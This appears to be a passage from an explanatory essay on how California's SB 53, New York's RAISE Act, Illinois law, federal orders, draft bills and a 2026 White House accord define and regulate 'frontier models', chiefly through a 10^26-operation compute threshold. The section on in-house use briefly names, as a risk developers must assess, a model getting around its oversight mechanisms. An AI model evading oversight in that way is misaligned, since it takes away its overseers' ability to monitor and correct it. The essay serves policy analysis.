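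Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

### Models that a company uses in-house

The voluntary commitments left it unclear when a company must assess a model that only its own staff use. SB 53 clarifies much of this for large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists internal use and the security of unreleased weights among the subjects that a framework must address. The company must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms. It must also review its assessments before deciding to deploy a model or use it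 extensively in-house.

A large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. If Larch had more than $500 million in revenue and its engineers spent eight months writing code with an unreleased frontier model, the state would probably learn of the risks before any customer had access to the model. The public might not, because the summaries go to the office.

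The company has some room to interpret "extensively." A week of trials by ten engineers is probably not extensive use, but Larch would still have to follow any commitments about such trials in its own framework.

### What the laws took from the voluntary texts

The California Legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

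California therefore took much of the law's content from what companies had promised. The reports that accompany new models and the protection of unreleased weights resemble the July 2023 commitments. The framework, in which a company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, is closer to the Seoul commitments. The act also gives a large developer's framework legal force by requiring the company to comply with what it has published.

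The legislature did not adopt the scope clause. SB 53's definition does not refer to other models, so a model stays in the category even if a competitor overtakes it, whereas GPT-4o could drop out under the Seoul footnote.

Elsewhere, the act still uses "frontier" in the old relative sense. In one finding, the legislature warns that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. "Frontier" there must mean the best models of the day, since a model can fall behind them and still be a "frontier model" under the act's definition. The legislature also concedes Senator Warner's point about less capable models, but puts off acting on it.

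### How well 10^26 picks out the leading models

When the order set the threshold, no known model exceeded it. Crowell & Moring report that a handful now do. They also report Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, which means the number would nearly double each year between those dates. By 2030, most of the models above the threshold, which the law will call "frontier models", will not be among the best of their time.

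The revenue test lessens this effect, because many of the 200 models may come from the same few large companies, and smaller developers would owe only the short report. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass an amendment to adopt them. Unless New York and Illinois then made the same changes, the three definitions would diverge.

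Efficient models below the threshold are a more serious difficulty. Epoch estimates that training Google's Gemma 3 27B, which outscores GPT-4, took about a fortieth of the threshold. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers, makes such results easier to achieve. A developer can use 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell a small model distilled from it. The large model is covered, and California would expect the company to manage the risks of using it. But the small model needs no report under SB 53, because the definition does not count the compute used to train the large one. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the amended Act does not.

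Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a question at length before answering, which takes computation every time someone uses them. The state laws count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the computation spent on each answer. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations that works for an hour on every question may outperform one trained with 10^26 operations that answers at once, but the laws treat only the second as a frontier model.

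Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude from such problems that a statute should cover large developers rather than particular models. They argue that a powerful system may combine several models with other software, and that its abilities depend on those additions and on the computation used to run it. A threshold based on a model's characteristics "may quickly become out of date", and letting an agency update it may not solve the problem. They point to banking and insurance, where American law often regulates the company because its products change quickly.

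This approach would handle distillation rather well. If the law covered Larch as a company, it would not matter which of its models had passed 10^26. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test, but a company qualifies as a large frontier developer only if it has also trained a model above the threshold. Revenue is also a weak measure because it tracks sales rather than danger. A new company with billions from investors and no customers could train the strongest model in the world and would have to file only the short report with California.

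Defenders of compute thresholds usually describe them as a first filter that developers can apply before training and without access to their rivals' models. Alternatives can be harder to apply. The performance clause considered for SB 1047 would have covered efficient models trained with less compute, but every developer of a capable small model would have had to work out whether their model matched a hypothetical one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

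How accurate a filter needs to be depends on what happens to the models it catches. SB 53 mainly requires documents, and most large developers say they already carry out the assessments behind them. Wrongly including a harmless model therefore adds little work, which is a fair answer to the complaint about 200 models in 2030. But the state laws have no second step for catching an efficient model that the filter misses. California's attorney general, unlike the European Commission, cannot designate a model below the threshold, even if one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turns out to be dangerous.

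### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under the state laws

OpenAI and Google released these two models before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not govern the original releases. The models still show that a compute threshold can be hard to check from outside. Neither company published the training compute, the number of parameters or the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot calculate the compute by multiplication, as they could for Llama 3.1.

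GPT-4.1 would have needed almost five times the training compute Epoch estimates for GPT-4 to reach the threshold. OpenAI sold it as a cheaper replacement for larger models, which suggests that it was not very big. A hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters would reach 10^26 operations only after about 83 trillion training tokens, more than twice what Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. GPT-4.1 therefore seems more likely than not to have fallen below the threshold, but a low price is weak evidence of size, and the 200 billion figure is invented.

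GPT-4.5 is a clearer case, since Lambert's guess about its training compute would put it at about twice the threshold. If OpenAI had distilled GPT-4.1 from GPT-4.5, the original RAISE Act would have covered GPT-4.1 as well, provided the compute for GPT-4.1 cost more than $5 million. Under the amended act, the distillation would not affect whether GPT-4.1 was covered. OpenAI has not said how the two models are related.

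It is harder for outsiders to tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is covered when the test is a compute threshold rather than a ranking. Google advertised the model as the leader, so anyone could see that it met the White House clause. Its leaderboard position is only weak evidence of whether its training compute passed 10^26 operations. A company knows this figure exactly, but the public can't see it. SB 53 does not require transparency reports to disclose training compute, so a critic who suspects that a company has wrongly left out a model has little information to work with unless the attorney general investigates.

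If Gemini did pass the threshold, SB 53 would have settled most of the dispute about timing. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, so publishing 22 days later would have been too late. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except when the primary purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have invoked that exception, since it said it released experimental models to collect feedback. The argument might succeed for a small group of invited testers, but it would be hard to maintain once Google had opened the model to every user of the Gemini app.

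### The federal government's classified threshold

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought a definition of frontier models back into federal policy without the 10^26 figure. Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily ask whether a model they are building qualifies and, if it does, give the government access to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the designation depends on a model's cyber capabilities, which officials measure with classified benchmarks. The government had until 1 August to settle the definition.

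This is close to the capability definition in Biden's order, except that an agency now does the testing. Unlike the state laws, it could cover a small, distilled model that is unusually good at hacking, though it would not cover one that is unusually good at biology. Because the benchmarks are secret, a developer cannot check its own model against them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. She also described a White House meeting that week with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, which officials had called to end confusion about the rules for frontier models.

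### The Great American AI Act draft

Congress has considered a federal law that would replace state laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), its main safety duties would apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained the most powerful models. California's law uses the same term and revenue threshold.

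The draft's duties are heavier than California's. Large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Before releasing a new model, they would have to disclose which risks they had assessed and what they had found. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating how companies build AI models.

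Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. Under the bill, a developer's precautions would be judged by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test that depends on the individual model rather than its size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes the bill's frontier models as "the largest and most capable systems" and says obligations would depend on what a system can do. Trahan's office told Saxena the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

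In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the pieces of the package could be recombined for a floor vote in December. None of the pieces had reached the House floor by then. Until Congress passes legislation, developers have to work with the state threshold of 10^26 and, if they volunteer, the classified federal one.

### The White House accord of September 2026

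On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. It commits their companies to internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord as one page long, with no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

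The nearest thing to a scope clause is the phrase "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", quoted in Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord, but the passages it quotes do not define "frontier models". They contain no compute figure, list of products or comparison with the best models. The July 2023 text did at least name GPT-4.

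The accord's title does not limit it to especially powerful systems either. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Arnold & Porter explain that the new term has the same legal meaning for now. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. Only Congress could adopt that definition, and the White House does not have to publish the proposal.

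The missing definition may do less harm than it would have done in 2023, because the sentence uses frontier models to identify the companies it covers. The first layer of controls monitors the capabilities and alignment of a company's "models during training and deployment", without repeating the word "frontier". Read literally, this commits a company that builds one frontier model to monitoring all its models, including small and distilled ones, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. The wording also covers training, so a company cannot postpone the controls until release. But a signatory could reply that the whole document concerns frontier models, as its subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", suggests, and that a minor release like GPT-4.1 was never included.

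Such an argument could end up in court. As with the 2023 commitments, a company that broke its promise could be accused of a deceptive practice, and Arnold & Porter warn that a listed company might also face action for misleading investors. They add that customers may write the accord's controls into contracts, and that courts may come to see those controls as the standard of reasonable care, even for companies that did not sign. A judge who had to define "frontier models" might well adopt the 10^26 definition, since three states already use it.

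The companies will have to choose an interpretation sooner than that. On 3 December 2026 they met officials to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by then. Each auditor will need a list of models to examine, and the company that hires the auditor will probably write it.
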